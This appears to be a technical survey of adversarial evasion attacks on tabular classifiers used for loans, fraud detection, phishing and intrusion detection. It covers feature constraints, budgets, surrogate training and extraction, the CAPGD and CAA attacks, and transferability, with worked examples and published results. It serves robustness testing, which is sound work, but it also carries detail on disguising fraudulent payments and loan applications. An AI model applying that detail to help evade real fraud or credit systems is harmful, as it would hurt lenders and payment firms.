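Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 websites labelled as phishing or legitimate, 45,000 bank marketing records and 32,500 records from Adult, a public dataset for predicting whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. The figures below are percentages of tested rows for a standard neural network, attacked without the optional addition.

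| Dataset | Misclassified, before repair | Misclassified, after repair | Misclassified and valid, before repair | Misclassified and valid, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 99.8 | 78.5 | 19.3 | 67.0 |
| Bank marketing | 77.1 | 54.5 | 9.9 | 28.4 |
| Adult | 86.6 | 72.6 | 16.3 | 32.5 |

The repair lowered the attack's raw success by 14 to 23 points, but the share of rows that were both misclassified and valid at least doubled, except on Adult, where it nearly doubled, from 16.3 to 32.5%. A tester who looked only at raw success would conclude that the repair had weakened the attack. The percentages somewhat overstate the attack's success because they count every misclassified row, including the 5 to 14% of rows that these networks got wrong without an attack.

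### Rules that are too loose or too strict

In these results, "valid" means valid under the mined rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the rules for completeness and soundness on 1,500 bank records. Completeness is the share of real rows that the rules accept. To measure soundness, they altered real rows so that each broke one of the four expert rules, then counted how many the mined rules rejected.

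| Mined rule set | Real rows accepted (%) | Broken rows caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 constraints | 99.1 | 7.1 |
| 5,000 constraints | 88.3 | 75.1 |
| 3.5 million constraints | 14.4 | 100.0 |

The smallest rule set accepts almost any row, so a test based on it counts impossible rows as successful attacks. The largest set rejects six out of seven genuine customers, so it would also reject most of the rows an attacker could really submit and make the model look far safer than it is. Using larger and better-balanced rule sets on the bank data reduced CaFA's success rate from about 78% to about 30%. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from an attack's success rate unless the report also describes the rules used.

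Even the chosen set of 5,000 rules rejects 12% of real bank rows, and the set for Adult rejects 15% of real rows. A tester can easily check for this by running unmodified test rows through the rules before any attack. Rows that fail need an explanation, since an attacker might start from one of them.

The hardest check is whether someone can build what the altered row describes. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 recent phishing pages, computed their features, ran several attacks, and tried to rewrite each page by hand to match the altered row. With the best version of the attack, they succeeded for about 55% of the pages without changing how the pages looked. Adding the mined constraints brought no improvement over changing few features. The mined set had missed fine relations between the proportions of different kinds of link, and repairing a row to fit the mined rules sometimes broke the real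 ones. Eleven pages are too few to rank the methods, but the results show that satisfying 5,000 mined rules does not guarantee that a row describes a page someone can build.

### Measuring the size of a change

The budget limits how much the attacker may change a row, even if the changed row is feasible. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of five attacks on eleven datasets, separates bounded attacks, which do as much damage as they can within a fixed limit, from unbounded attacks, which look for the smallest change that flips the decision. An unbounded attack may flip the decision on nearly every row, so its success rate means little unless the tester also reports how large the changes were.

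Most researchers measure the size of a change with an L-p distance. L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L0 is the number of features changed. Which change is smallest can depend on the distance used. The invented applicant must lower his score from 0.52 to 0.40, and the table shows the smallest change that achieves this under each distance, rounded up to the next 10 euros.

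| Distance | Stated income | Amount requested | Stated debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | +450 | −2,250 | −1,130 |
| L2 | +560 | −2,100 | −700 |
| L0 | +1,020 | unchanged | unchanged |

Under L0, asking for 6,740 euros less would be as small a change as the last line, since each alters only one feature. L-p distances also handle categories poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, switching housing from "rents" to "owns" moves that column by 1, as much as raising income from nothing to 8,000 euros. Papers also scale features differently, so their limits are not comparable. CaFA limits each change to a thirtieth of the feature's range, while Zeng and colleagues allow a change of 0.1 in numeric columns divided by their standard deviation.

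### Closeness to real data

An altered row can be close to the original and still look odd beside other customers' rows. He et al. therefore measure four properties: proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity. Together, these cover how closely the altered row resembles the original, how few features the attack changed and how well the row fits the statistical distribution of the data. They reason that a person reading a table can easily spot a changed value, so an attacker who wants to escape notice has to keep the whole row plausible.

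Silva and colleagues build closeness into the success rate itself. Their tool, AURORA, adds the Euclidean distance over rescaled numeric features to a count of the category columns that changed, and compares the sum with a threshold

$$T = 2C + \sum_{j} |\text{median}(X_j)|$$

Here $C$ is the number of categorical features, each of which contributes 2 because switching category alters two columns of zeros and ones, and the sum runs over the numeric features. Let $x$ be the amount by which the distance exceeds $T$, or zero if it does not. The tool then multiplies the success rate by a weight:

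$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & x = 0 \\ 1 - 0.9\,x/T & 0 < x \le T \\ \dfrac{T}{20\,(x - T/2)} & x > T \end{cases}$$

An attack's success rate is reduced to a tenth of its original value when its distance is twice the threshold, and to about 3% when it is three times the threshold. Attacks beyond the threshold also receive an extra penalty for invalid categories.

Silva and colleagues applied this adjustment to attacks on a tree ensemble that detects network intrusions from two numeric and two categorical features. The original HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the decisions, but its typical distance was 147, compared with a threshold of about 4. After the adjustment, the rate fell to 0.12%. A version of HopSkipJump that rounded its output to valid types changed 42.9% of the decisions at a distance of 4.0, and all of these remained changed after the adjustment.

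The threshold explains why the second version escaped. Two categorical features contribute 4 to the threshold, and the numeric features only about 0.03. An attacker can therefore replace both the protocol and the connection state of a record, and the record will still count as fully realistic, although the tool does not check whether the new protocol and state can occur together. Silva and colleagues leave relations between features to future work. One of their adjusted rates is higher than the raw rate, which the formula does not allow, so small differences between their figures are weak evidence.

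### What a change costs and what it earns

Kireev and colleagues limit the attacker's spending instead. They define a cost $c(x, x')$ for turning row $x$ into row $x'$, usually the sum of a price for each changed feature, and offer two kinds of limit. Under a cost limit, the attacker spends at most a fixed budget $\varepsilon$ on any row. Under a utility limit, he compares the cost with the gain $g$ from a successful attack and goes ahead only if

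$$g(x') - c(x, x') \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest profit he will accept.

Suppose that disguising a fraudulent payment costs 40 dollars. The attacker makes 160 dollars if the payment brings in 200, but loses 10 if it brings in only 30, so he would attempt only the first. Because both attacks cost the same, a cost limit of 50 dollars allows both and a limit of 35 forbids both. A utility limit allows only the profitable one. A fraud team will want a test that makes this distinction, since it loses 200 dollars in one case and 30 in the other.

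Unlike a distance, a price can differ between raising and lowering a feature, and it applies to categories as easily as to numbers. For online payments, Kireev and colleagues priced changing the device type at 10 cents, the email domain at 20 cents and the type of payment card at about 20 dollars. With these prices, their attack on one neural network succeeded on nearly every fraud they tried and earned 125 dollars on average.

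In their view, an attack need not be imperceptible, and visibility matters to a fraudster only because it makes someone more likely to stop the payment. The profit calculation can include that risk. If a reviewer blocks one disguised payment in four, the expected gain on 200 dollars falls to 150, and the profit after costs falls to 110. He et al. keep imperceptibility as a criterion, which in effect assumes that a person looks at the row. If a machine decides alone, their measures of closeness may rule out profitable attacks.

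The weak point of the approach is its list of what each change costs the attacker. Kireev and colleagues reply that a defender needs only a lower bound on these costs, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. The attacker's gain is harder to estimate. For home loans, they count the whole loan as profit and so report average profits of 400,000 to 600,000 dollars, which makes sense only for a borrower who never intended to repay anything. They also assume that the attacker's changes do not affect the gain. This is false for the invented applicant, who asks for 9,600 euros instead of 12,000, but Kireev and colleagues report that dropping the assumption made little difference in their experiments.

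A tester who puts a price on each change still needs rules about which rows are feasible. Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another and treated the rest as independent, so their tests include no relations between features. On the loan data, a tester would need both the prices and the instalment formula.

### Enforcing the rules during the attack or afterwards

A tester who has a list of rules can build them into the attack, or run the attack without them and then discard the invalid rows. Discarding is easier, and Zeng and colleagues measured how misleading it can be by attacking the same neural networks under four protocols. The first ignores the rules. The second filters the invalid rows out of the first protocol's results. The third repairs the main rules after every step of the attack, by recomputing the instalment for loans and restoring a single category for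 payments. The fourth also freezes the features that the attacker cannot change. Every run used CAPGD, a variant of PGD for tabular data, but the first two protocols turned off its usual handling of domain rules.

The table gives two results for each dataset. The first is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the model ranks risky rows above safe ones and suits data where the risky class is rare. The second is the number of valid flips, averaged over three runs. A valid flip is a row whose decision changed and that satisfied every rule.

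| Data and measure | No attack | Rules ignored | Filtered afterwards | Rules enforced | Rules and mutability enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, area | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Loans, valid flips | – | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments, area | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Online payments, valid flips | – | 0 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments, area | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
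| Simulated card payments, valid flips | – | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, a tester who discarded invalid rows after the attack would have found about 4 successful attacks and called the model safe. With the same limit on the size of a change, an attack that followed the rules succeeded more than 2,800 times. The filtered count mostly reflected how often the attack broke the rules. When CAPGD ran without the rules, 0.1% of the loan rows it produced were valid, compared with 38.9% for Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses the model's scores, on the same kind of network.

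Freezing features helped the attacker on loans but hindered it on online payments, so lenders and payment companies can draw opposite conclusions about this precaution. On loans, enforcing the rules without freezing features produced about 2,830 flips, of which 2,071 (73%) were valid. Freezing barely changed the total but made every flip valid. The repair step fixed the instalment but not the other relations, such as the one between open and total accounts, and freezing the credit bureau's columns probably stopped the attack from breaking those. On online payments, freezing removed most of the features the model relied on, and valid flips fell from 94 to 4.

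Zeng and colleagues' payment results may understate the danger. As they describe the method, the attack can move a column by at most 0.1, and the repair then restores the category with the largest value, which is always the original one. Because no category changes, the test doesn't cover a fraudster who pays 20 dollars for a different type of card. They also count flips in both directions, so some of the loan flips may be errors no applicant would want, where the model now refuses a good borrower.

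The protocol can also change which model looks best. Under Square Attack on online payments, the neural network ranked first of three models when the rules were ignored and last after filtering, while XGBoost moved from last to first. The neural network's filtered result, 0.432, is almost the same as its result without any attack, so the filtered ranking probably reflects little more than how well the models performed before the attack. XGBoost was the only model that Zeng and colleagues did not test under the protocols that enforce the rules, so its rank under them is unknown.

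AURORA's adjustment is a milder form of filtering after the attack, and it can also make a model look more robust than it is. Silva and colleagues combine several success rates into a robustness score from 0 to 100. In the worst case, their intrusion detector scored 73 against the original attacks, after the discount for distance, and 13 against attacks that respect the type rules. They present the 73 as a warning about how a user might misjudge a model.

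### An attacker who does not know the rules

Enforcing rules that the attacker has never seen would make a partial-knowledge test overstate the threat. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the difference by running their attacks without the mined relations, to represent an attacker with no data to mine. This attacker still knew the types and ranges of the features. Using plain TabPGD on phishing sites, for example, he succeeded on 19.3% of rows instead of 67.0%, as the earlier table shows.

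Most of that loss disappeared on phishing sites when the attack changed as few features as possible. It then succeeded on 47.4% of rows when the attacker did not know the relations and 58.5% when he did. The corresponding figures were 16.0% and 27.3% on the bank data, and 20.4% and 32.4% on Adult. The evolutionary search MOEVA lost less than five percentage points on each of the three datasets, though its success rate on the bank data was under 9% either way, which left little room for a drop. The original row is a real record that normally satisfies every relation, and the attack can break a relation only by changing one of its columns. An attacker who changes two features out of ten will therefore often satisfy relations he does not know. Equalities allow fewer changes, which may be why the attacks of Simonetto and colleagues on loan data nearly always failed when the attacker did not know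 the relations.

An attacker with similar data can mine rules from it himself. Like the tester, he can make them too strict or too loose, but the stakes are higher for him. If his rules are too strict, he overlooks changes that would have worked. If they are too loose, he submits rows that the system rejects, and each one uses up one of his limited attempts. A fraudster may lose a card this way, and the loan applicant, who can apply once a month, has to wait a month to try again.

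## Training a surrogate and crafting the attack

An attacker who can submit only a few rows to the target has to do most of his work on a surrogate. A tester who simulates this attacker goes through six steps:

1. Obtain labelled rows that resemble the target's data.
2. Choose a type of model for the surrogate.
3. Train the surrogate and, where possible, compare its decisions with the target's.
4. Attack the surrogate.
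5. Repair each changed row, then check it against the rules and the budget.
6. Submit the rows that pass to the target and count its wrong decisions.

The tester can look inside both models and find out which step failed. The attacker usually learns only that the bank refused.

### Where the training rows come from

The attacker can train the surrogate on part of the target's own training set, on other data from the same distribution, or on rows that the target has labelled. In the third case, called model extraction, the attacker submits rows to the target, records its answers and trains the surrogate to reproduce them. Simonetto and colleagues found that transfer attacks on classifiers of loans and phishing addresses can succeed without any of the target's own training rows.

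Labels from past loans show who defaulted, while labels from the bank's answers show whom it refused. An applicant who scores 0.45 but would have repaid is a good borrower in the loan data and a refusal in the bank's answers, because the score is above the invented bank's threshold of 0.40. A surrogate trained on the bank's answers therefore also learns the bank's threshold and its mistakes.

Outcome data also exclude the applicants a lender refused. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* that every row in the Lending Club data is a loan that the company granted. A surrogate trained on such data has no examples of refused applicants, who are the people with a reason to attack. Their experiments cannot measure how much this matters, because the target models were trained on the same granted loans.

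If the target returns probabilities, the surrogate can learn from those. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* does this for three targets: two foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, and XGBoost. For each target, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* trains a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 128 units, to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs. With $p$ for the target's probability of refusal and $q$ for the surrogate's, the usual form of this measure for two classes is

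$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The surrogate's training loss is zero when its probability matches the bank's. If the bank gives an applicant 0.52 and the surrogate gives him 0.40, the loss is about 0.03. With label-only access, the attacker learns much less from each query, since scores of 0.41 and 0.95 both come back as "refused". The loan applicant also can't make enough queries to extract the model, because he can apply only once a month.

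The rows need cleaning whatever their source. Simonetto and colleagues removed every column that a lender could not have known when the customer applied, and they warn that most prepared versions of the Lending Club data still contain such columns, which make prediction trivial. A surrogate that relies on one of them will look accurate but give little weight to the features an applicant controls. Rows may also be duplicated. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* found that about 41% of the records in one network traffic dataset were exact copies of others. If copies of a record appear in both the training and test rows, the surrogate will seem to match the target better than it does.

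### Choosing the surrogate

A surrogate's accuracy is easy to check but is a poor guide to how well the attack will work on the target. In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, Mathov and colleagues trained surrogate networks on data about Home Credit consumer loans and intensive-care patients. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one. The surrogates scored 0.73 and 0.88 on held-out data, close to the 0.75 and 0.91 of gradient-boosted trees. The attack fooled the surrogates on 98% and 94% of rows, but only 20 to 38% of the adversarial examples also fooled the tree-based targets.

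A better criterion is agreement with the target, which is the share of unaltered rows on which the two models make the same decision. The overall share can mislead when one class is rare. If the target flags 20 payments in 1,000 and the surrogate flags none, they agree on 98% of payments, but the surrogate is useless. A tester should calculate agreement separately for the rows that the target flags, because the attack starts from those. An attacker who never sees the target's decisions cannot measure agreement.

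The surrogate should also be smooth, so that its gradient points in roughly the same direction over the distance the attack will cover. This is why an attacker might choose a neural network even if he suspects that the target is a tree ensemble. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked rows with their correct labels, may produce a more useful surrogate, though the evidence comes from images. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than attacks made on ordinary ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested ten surrogates, one from each tenth of a ranking of 68 defended models, and found no consistent link between a surrogate's robustness and transfer. The two results are compatible because the second study compared defended models only with one another,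 and some adversarial training may help the attacker even if more of it doesn't help further. Ten models are also too few to detect a moderate effect.

In a 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues found that none of their three tabular networks was reliably the best surrogate. An attacker who cannot tell which is best can attack several at once by following the gradient of their average loss. A change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one model. But the surrogates should differ in design. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a basic attack on four convolutional networks together fooled those four at least 99% of the time, but fooled four transformer-based networks only 32 to 68% of the time.

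Tabular foundation models make step 3 much easier, because the attacker supplies his labelled rows as context and does no training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks made on such models transfer to random forests and XGBoost, and to a lesser extent to neural networks for tables. In some cases these attacks worked better than attacks made on a conventional surrogate. The models accepted at most 500 features, which ruled out the botnet data, and in practice about 10,000 context rows. To choose those rows, Djilani and colleagues drew ten random samples, with and without balancing the classes, and kept the one that gave the best predictions on held-out data. An attacker could do the same with his own data.

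### One step on a small surrogate

Suppose an attacker has trained a surrogate that refuses an applicant whenever this score is positive:

$$s = 2\cdot\text{debt} - 1.5\cdot\text{income} + 0.5\cdot\text{age} - 0.2$$

All features range from 0 to 1. The applicant has debt of 0.7, income of 0.4 and age of 0.5, so the score is 1.4 − 0.6 + 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.85, and the surrogate predicts a refusal.

The gradient of the score is (2, −1.5, 0.5). To lower the score, the attack should reduce debt, raise income and reduce age. The applicant cannot change his age, so the attack multiplies the gradient by a mask, which is 1 for each mutable feature and 0 for each fixed one. A sign step of size $t$ then lowers debt by $t$ and raises income by $t$, which reduces the score by $3.5t$.

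| Step | Debt | Income | Age | Score | Surrogate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 | Refuse |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Refuse |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.025 | Approve |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | Approve |

With the mask holding the applicant's age fixed, a step of 0.22 leaves the score at 0.08, and the surrogate still predicts refusal. Without the mask, the same step would give a score of −0.03, enough to change the prediction, but it would also make him younger.

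### CAPGD

Real surrogates curve, and real tables have rules between columns, so one step is seldom enough. CAPGD, short for constrained adaptive projected gradient descent, repeats the step and adapts it as it goes. It tries to raise a loss from which it has subtracted the penalties for broken rules:

$$\mathcal{L}'(x) = \ell(h(x), y) - \sum_{\omega\in\Omega} \text{penalty}(x,\omega)$$

Here $h$ is the model under attack, $y$ the correct label, $\ell$ the ordinary loss and $\Omega$ the set of rules. One iteration, as Simonetto and colleagues give it in the 2024 paper, has two parts:

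$$z^{k+1} = P_S\big(x^k + \eta^k\,\nabla \mathcal{L}'(x^k)\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = R_\Omega\Big(P_S\big(x^k + \alpha\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + (1-\alpha)(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)\Big)$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. $P_S$ moves the row back to within the allowed distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, and $\eta^k$ is the current step size. The 2023 preprint also describes two operations that the formula omits. The attack sets the gradient to zero for every immutable feature, as in the worked example, and then scales the rest to a length of 1. Unlike a sign step, this scaling keeps the proportions between features. On the small surrogate, the masked direction that lowers the score is (−2, 1.5, 0), which has length 2.5, so the scaled direction is −0.8 for debt and +0.6 for income.

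The second line adds momentum, which damps sudden reversals. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the new change is three quarters of the gradient step plus a quarter of the previous change. If the last iteration lowered debt by 0.04 and the gradient step would lower it by 0.08, the attack lowers it by 0.07. If the gradient step would instead raise debt by 0.08, the attack raises it by only 0.05.

The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, twice the allowed distance. With the usual limit of 0.5, the first step on the small surrogate would take debt to −0.1 and income to 1.0, and the projection brings them back to 0.3 and 0.7, where the score is −0.40. At set checkpoints the attack halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

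- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised $\mathcal{L}'$.
- The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss so far has not improved since.

Simonetto and colleagues ran ten iterations, which puts the checkpoints after iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. With checkpoints this close together, a single step that fails to raise the loss is enough to halve the step size.

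CAPGD runs once from the original row and once from a random row within the allowed distance, in case every improvement near the original breaks a rule. In the 2023 preprint, the attack also restarts from the row with the highest loss so far each time it halves its step. The 2024 listing of the algorithm omits this restart but still returns the row with the highest loss rather than the last one.

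Finally, the repair operator $R_\Omega$ enforces some rules exactly. When a rule sets one feature equal to a formula, the operator calculates the formula and overwrites the feature. For example, it recalculates a loan's monthly instalment when the attack changes the loan amount. According to the preprint, repair also rounds whole-number features towards their original values, so a value raised from 10 accounts to 11.7 becomes 11 and stays within bounds. Repair does not enforce inequalities, or equalities with several features on each side, so the attack relies on the penalties for those.

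The papers contain two misprints that could mislead someone implementing CAPGD. In the momentum term, the 2023 preprint has $x^{k+1}$ instead of $x^{k-1}$, which would define the new row in terms of itself. The 2024 paper describes the 75% condition backwards in the sentence that introduces it, but the inequality below is correct.

### Which parts of CAPGD matter

Simonetto and colleagues removed one part of CAPGD at a time and attacked the targets directly. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for some of their models. Higher accuracy means the attack was weaker without the removed part.

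| Data and target | No attack | Full CAPGD | No repair | No random start | No start from the original | No adaptive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
| Loans, TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 10.8 | 33.1 | 7.3 |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 11.8 | 34.6 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 17.5 | 20.7 | 42.3 |

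Repair made a difference only on the loan dataset, whose rules include equalities that repair can fix. The adaptive step mattered most on the other two datasets. The comparison omits momentum, so its contribution is unknown.

The overall gain over earlier gradient attacks is less certain. In the 2024 paper, CAPGD lowers accuracy by up to 81 points more than its predecessor, CPGD, which has a fixed schedule of step sizes and no momentum. The largest difference is on phishing addresses, where TabTransformer's accuracy was 91.9% under CPGD and 10.9% under CAPGD. But in the 2023 preprint, CPGD had cut TabTransformer to 21.8% on the same data, and on loans it cut RLN to 1.9%, compared with 26.5% for CAPGD. The phishing networks have the same accuracy without an attack in both versions, so the change probably comes from the attack code. A tester who reimplements either attack should first try to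 reproduce a published result.

Complicated rules can stop CAPGD altogether. On the botnet data, which have 360 rules, it found no adversarial examples against any of five networks. Simonetto and colleagues then enforced only some of the rules to find the cause. A single equality was enough to make the attack fail. It involves 90 features and requires two different sums of packet counts to match, so the repair operator cannot fix it by overwriting one column. The attack also weakened as they enforced more of the 324 inequalities between traffic statistics. It cut TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to 43.0% with a tenth of them, to 84.5% with half, and to 95.3% with all. The network was the same throughout, so its high robust accuracy under the full rules reflects how hard they are for a gradient attack to satisfy. MOEVA, the evolutionary search, cut the same network's accuracy to zero with every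 rule in force.

### The CAA cascade

CAA, the constrained adaptive attack, first sets aside the rows that the model already gets wrong. It runs CAPGD on the others and accepts a modified row only if it satisfies every rule, the model misclassifies it, and it lies within the allowed distance. If a row fails any of these tests, CAA restores its original values, runs MOEVA on it, and applies the same tests to the result. If MOEVA fails too, CAA returns the original row. The 2023 version ran CPGD before these two attacks.

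The final check is necessary because repair can push a row beyond the allowed distance, and because CAPGD keeps the row with the highest loss minus penalties. A row with a very high loss that slightly breaks a rule can therefore replace an earlier valid row that already fooled the model. A tester can avoid losing the earlier row by applying the three tests after every iteration and keeping any row that passes.

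The two attacks succeed on partly different rows. Across four datasets and five networks, CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows where the other attacks in the comparison failed, and MOEVA on 953. Against RLN on loans, CAA took 10 seconds, while MOEVA alone took 50. On botnet traffic, CAPGD never succeeded, so running it first only added time. CAA took 112 seconds against RLN there, compared with 98 for MOEVA alone.

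When CAA runs on a surrogate, all of these decisions depend on the surrogate. If the surrogate already approves a bad borrower, CAA leaves his application unchanged, and a bank that refused him before will do so again. This could affect many rows in the loan data, where the networks recognise only about two thirds of bad loans. The tester should start from the rows that the target refuses and attack all of them, including those that the surrogate approves.

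### Categorical features

A gradient shows how the loss responds to a small change in a value, but a category such as "rents" can't change by a small amount. A common solution is to treat the zero-or-one columns that encode categories as numbers during the attack, then restore a single category afterwards. With a small budget, this can leave every category unchanged, as in the payment tests of Zeng and colleagues. If the attack measures Euclidean distance over these columns, a limit of 0.5 prevents any change of category, because switching from "rents" to "owns" is a distance of 1.41. A tester should check that the attack was able to change the categories before concluding that they are safe. Another option is to freeze the categories during the gradient attack and change them with a search such as MOEVA, which doesn't need a gradient.

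An older approach learns a new representation of the whole row. In 2020, Mathov and colleagues trained a network to turn each row into an embedding, a short list of numbers (4 for the consumer loans and 20 for intensive care). The training moved the embeddings of rows in the same class closer together and those of rows in different classes further apart. They then froze this network and trained a single neuron on its output to predict the class. Together, the network and neuron formed a surrogate with a gradient, even though the original rows mixed numbers and categories.

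Their attack changed as few features as possible. In each round it picked the mutable feature with the largest gradient, adjusted all the features picked so far, and moved each value to the nearest legal one. It stopped as soon as the surrogate's decision changed. On average it changed 2.3 of 52 features in the consumer loan data and 3.5 of 126 in the intensive care data.

Mathov and colleagues represented categories as consecutive integers. Even with the embedding, their attack changed a category by adding a number to its code, so the category it reached could depend on the order of the numbering. The last step also checked each feature separately, so it prevented a negative number of children but not a year of death before the year of birth. Later attacks such as CAPGD handle relations between features explicitly. The 2020 attack is now mainly of historical interest, although its modest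 results against tree-based targets are still a useful warning that high success rates on a surrogate may not carry over to the target.

### Why the target may still refuse

An attack can succeed on the surrogate and fail on the target for several reasons. The table illustrates them with the small surrogate, following the same three steps in three altered situations. In the first, the form records income and debt only in tenths of the scale, so the attack has to round. In the second, the target has a constant of −0.1 instead of −0.2. In the third, the target uses the surrogate's formula but adds twice the gap between the stated income and the income the bank can see in the applicant's account, a feature the attacker does not know about. Positive scores mean refusal.

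| Step | Surrogate | Surrogate after rounding | Target with another constant | Target with a hidden feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | −0.025 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.40 |

**The surrogate and target disagree from the start.** The tester can detect this before any attack by comparing the two models' decisions on unaltered rows. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* also checks the target itself by submitting each unaltered row twice. If the two answers differ, some of the changed decisions the tester later counts may be due to chance.

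The same work compares its attack with random noise under the same limit, which tests whether the surrogate's gradient helped. The attack beat the noise in most settings, but the noise was a weak baseline. It changed each feature by a random amount up to the limit, averaging half the limit, while the attack could use the full limit. On the small surrogate with a limit of 0.30, such noise in debt and income would get an approval less than 2% of the time. Moving each feature by the full 0.30 in a random direction would succeed 25% of the time. A comparison with full-size random changes would better show how much the gradient contributes.

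Repairing a row can undo the attack. At a step of 0.25, rounding moves debt from 0.45 back to 0.50 and income from 0.65 back to 0.60, and the surrogate's decision returns to a refusal. The tester can spot this by recording the surrogate's decision before and after repair. If many rows fool the surrogate only before repair, the attack needs to repair rows as it runs, as CAPGD does, or move further before the final repair. Without this comparison, the tester may blame poor transfer for the failure of rows that no longer fooled even the surrogate.

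**The surrogate lacks a feature that the target uses.** The feature is the gap between stated and visible income, which is zero on every honest form. The two models therefore give every honest applicant the same score, and no test on unaltered rows would reveal the difference. When the attacker raises his stated income by 0.30, the surrogate's score falls by 0.45 but the target's rises by 0.15. The tester can find the cause by grouping the failed rows by the features that the attack changed. Rows with a higher stated income fail, while rows that change only debt can succeed, since lowering debt by 0.45 brings both scores to −0.05. The attacker can make this comparison only if he can try several times.

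**The attack stops at the surrogate's boundary.** A step of 0.25 is just enough for the surrogate to approve the row, but the target, which has a slightly different constant, rejects that row and approves only the one with a step of 0.30. If this is the problem, the failed rows will cluster just past the surrogate's boundary, and rows that go further will succeed more often. CAPGD is less prone to this failure because it keeps raising the loss after the decision has changed. Mathov and colleagues' attack stopped as soon as the decision changed, which may be one reason so few of its examples fooled the trees.

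## When an attack on one binary classifier also fools another

An adversarial example made on a surrogate transfers if it also crosses the target's decision boundary. For two linear classifiers, the weights determine exactly how far the attacker must move the input. For nonlinear models, the same calculation is only approximate. Researchers have also proved some results about when classifiers must share adversarial examples and when they need not.

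### Two linear classifiers

Suppose that both models refuse an applicant whose score is positive. The surrogate's score is $s(x) = u \cdot x + c$ and the target's is $t(x) = w \cdot x + d$, where $u$ and $w$ hold one weight per feature. The attacker sees only the surrogate. Its score falls fastest in the direction opposite to $u$, so he takes a step of length $r$ that way:

$$x' = x - r\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}$$

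The norm $\|u\|$ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Putting the new row into the target gives

$$t(x') = t(x) - r\,\frac{w \cdot u}{\|u\|} = t(x) - r\,\|w\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The target's score therefore falls by the length of the step, times the norm of the target's weights, times the cosine of the angle. If the vectors point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the step works as well as one designed for the target. If they are at right angles, the target's score does not change, and if the angle is wider still, the step raises it.

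Let the surrogate's score be $0.6a + 0.8b - 1$ and the target's $0.8a + 0.6b - 1$, and start from the row (1, 1). Both scores are 0.4, both weight vectors have norm 1, and the cosine between them is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. If the attacker moves the row directly against the surrogate's weight vector, the surrogate's score reaches zero after a step of 0.40 and the target's after 0.40/0.96, or about 0.417. A step of 0.41 lowers the surrogate's score to −0.01 but the target's only to about 0.006, so it fools only the surrogate. A step of 0.45 lowers the scores to −0.05 and −0.032 and fools both.

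Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the same kind of gap between trained models in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). On handwritten digits, an attack had to move an image an average distance of 1.64 to cross one neural network's boundary. In that direction, a second network's boundary was on average 0.32 from the first. Their attacks could move an image by up to 5, which was usually enough to cross both boundaries.

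The choice of distance also affects transfer. If the budget limits the largest single change, the best attack on the surrogate moves every feature by the full amount and uses only the signs of the weights. If it limits the sum of the changes, the best attack puts the whole change into the feature with the largest weight. The table shows how far each score falls per unit of budget in the example.

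| Budget limits | Features changed | Surrogate | Target | Target, if the attacker knew its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Both, in proportion to the surrogate's weights | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Largest single change | Both equally | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Sum of changes | Only *b* | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

An attack computed on the surrogate works as well as one computed on the target when the limit is on the largest change to any feature, because every weight has the same sign in both models. If the limit is on the sum of the changes instead, the attack loses a quarter of its effect because the most important feature differs between the two models.

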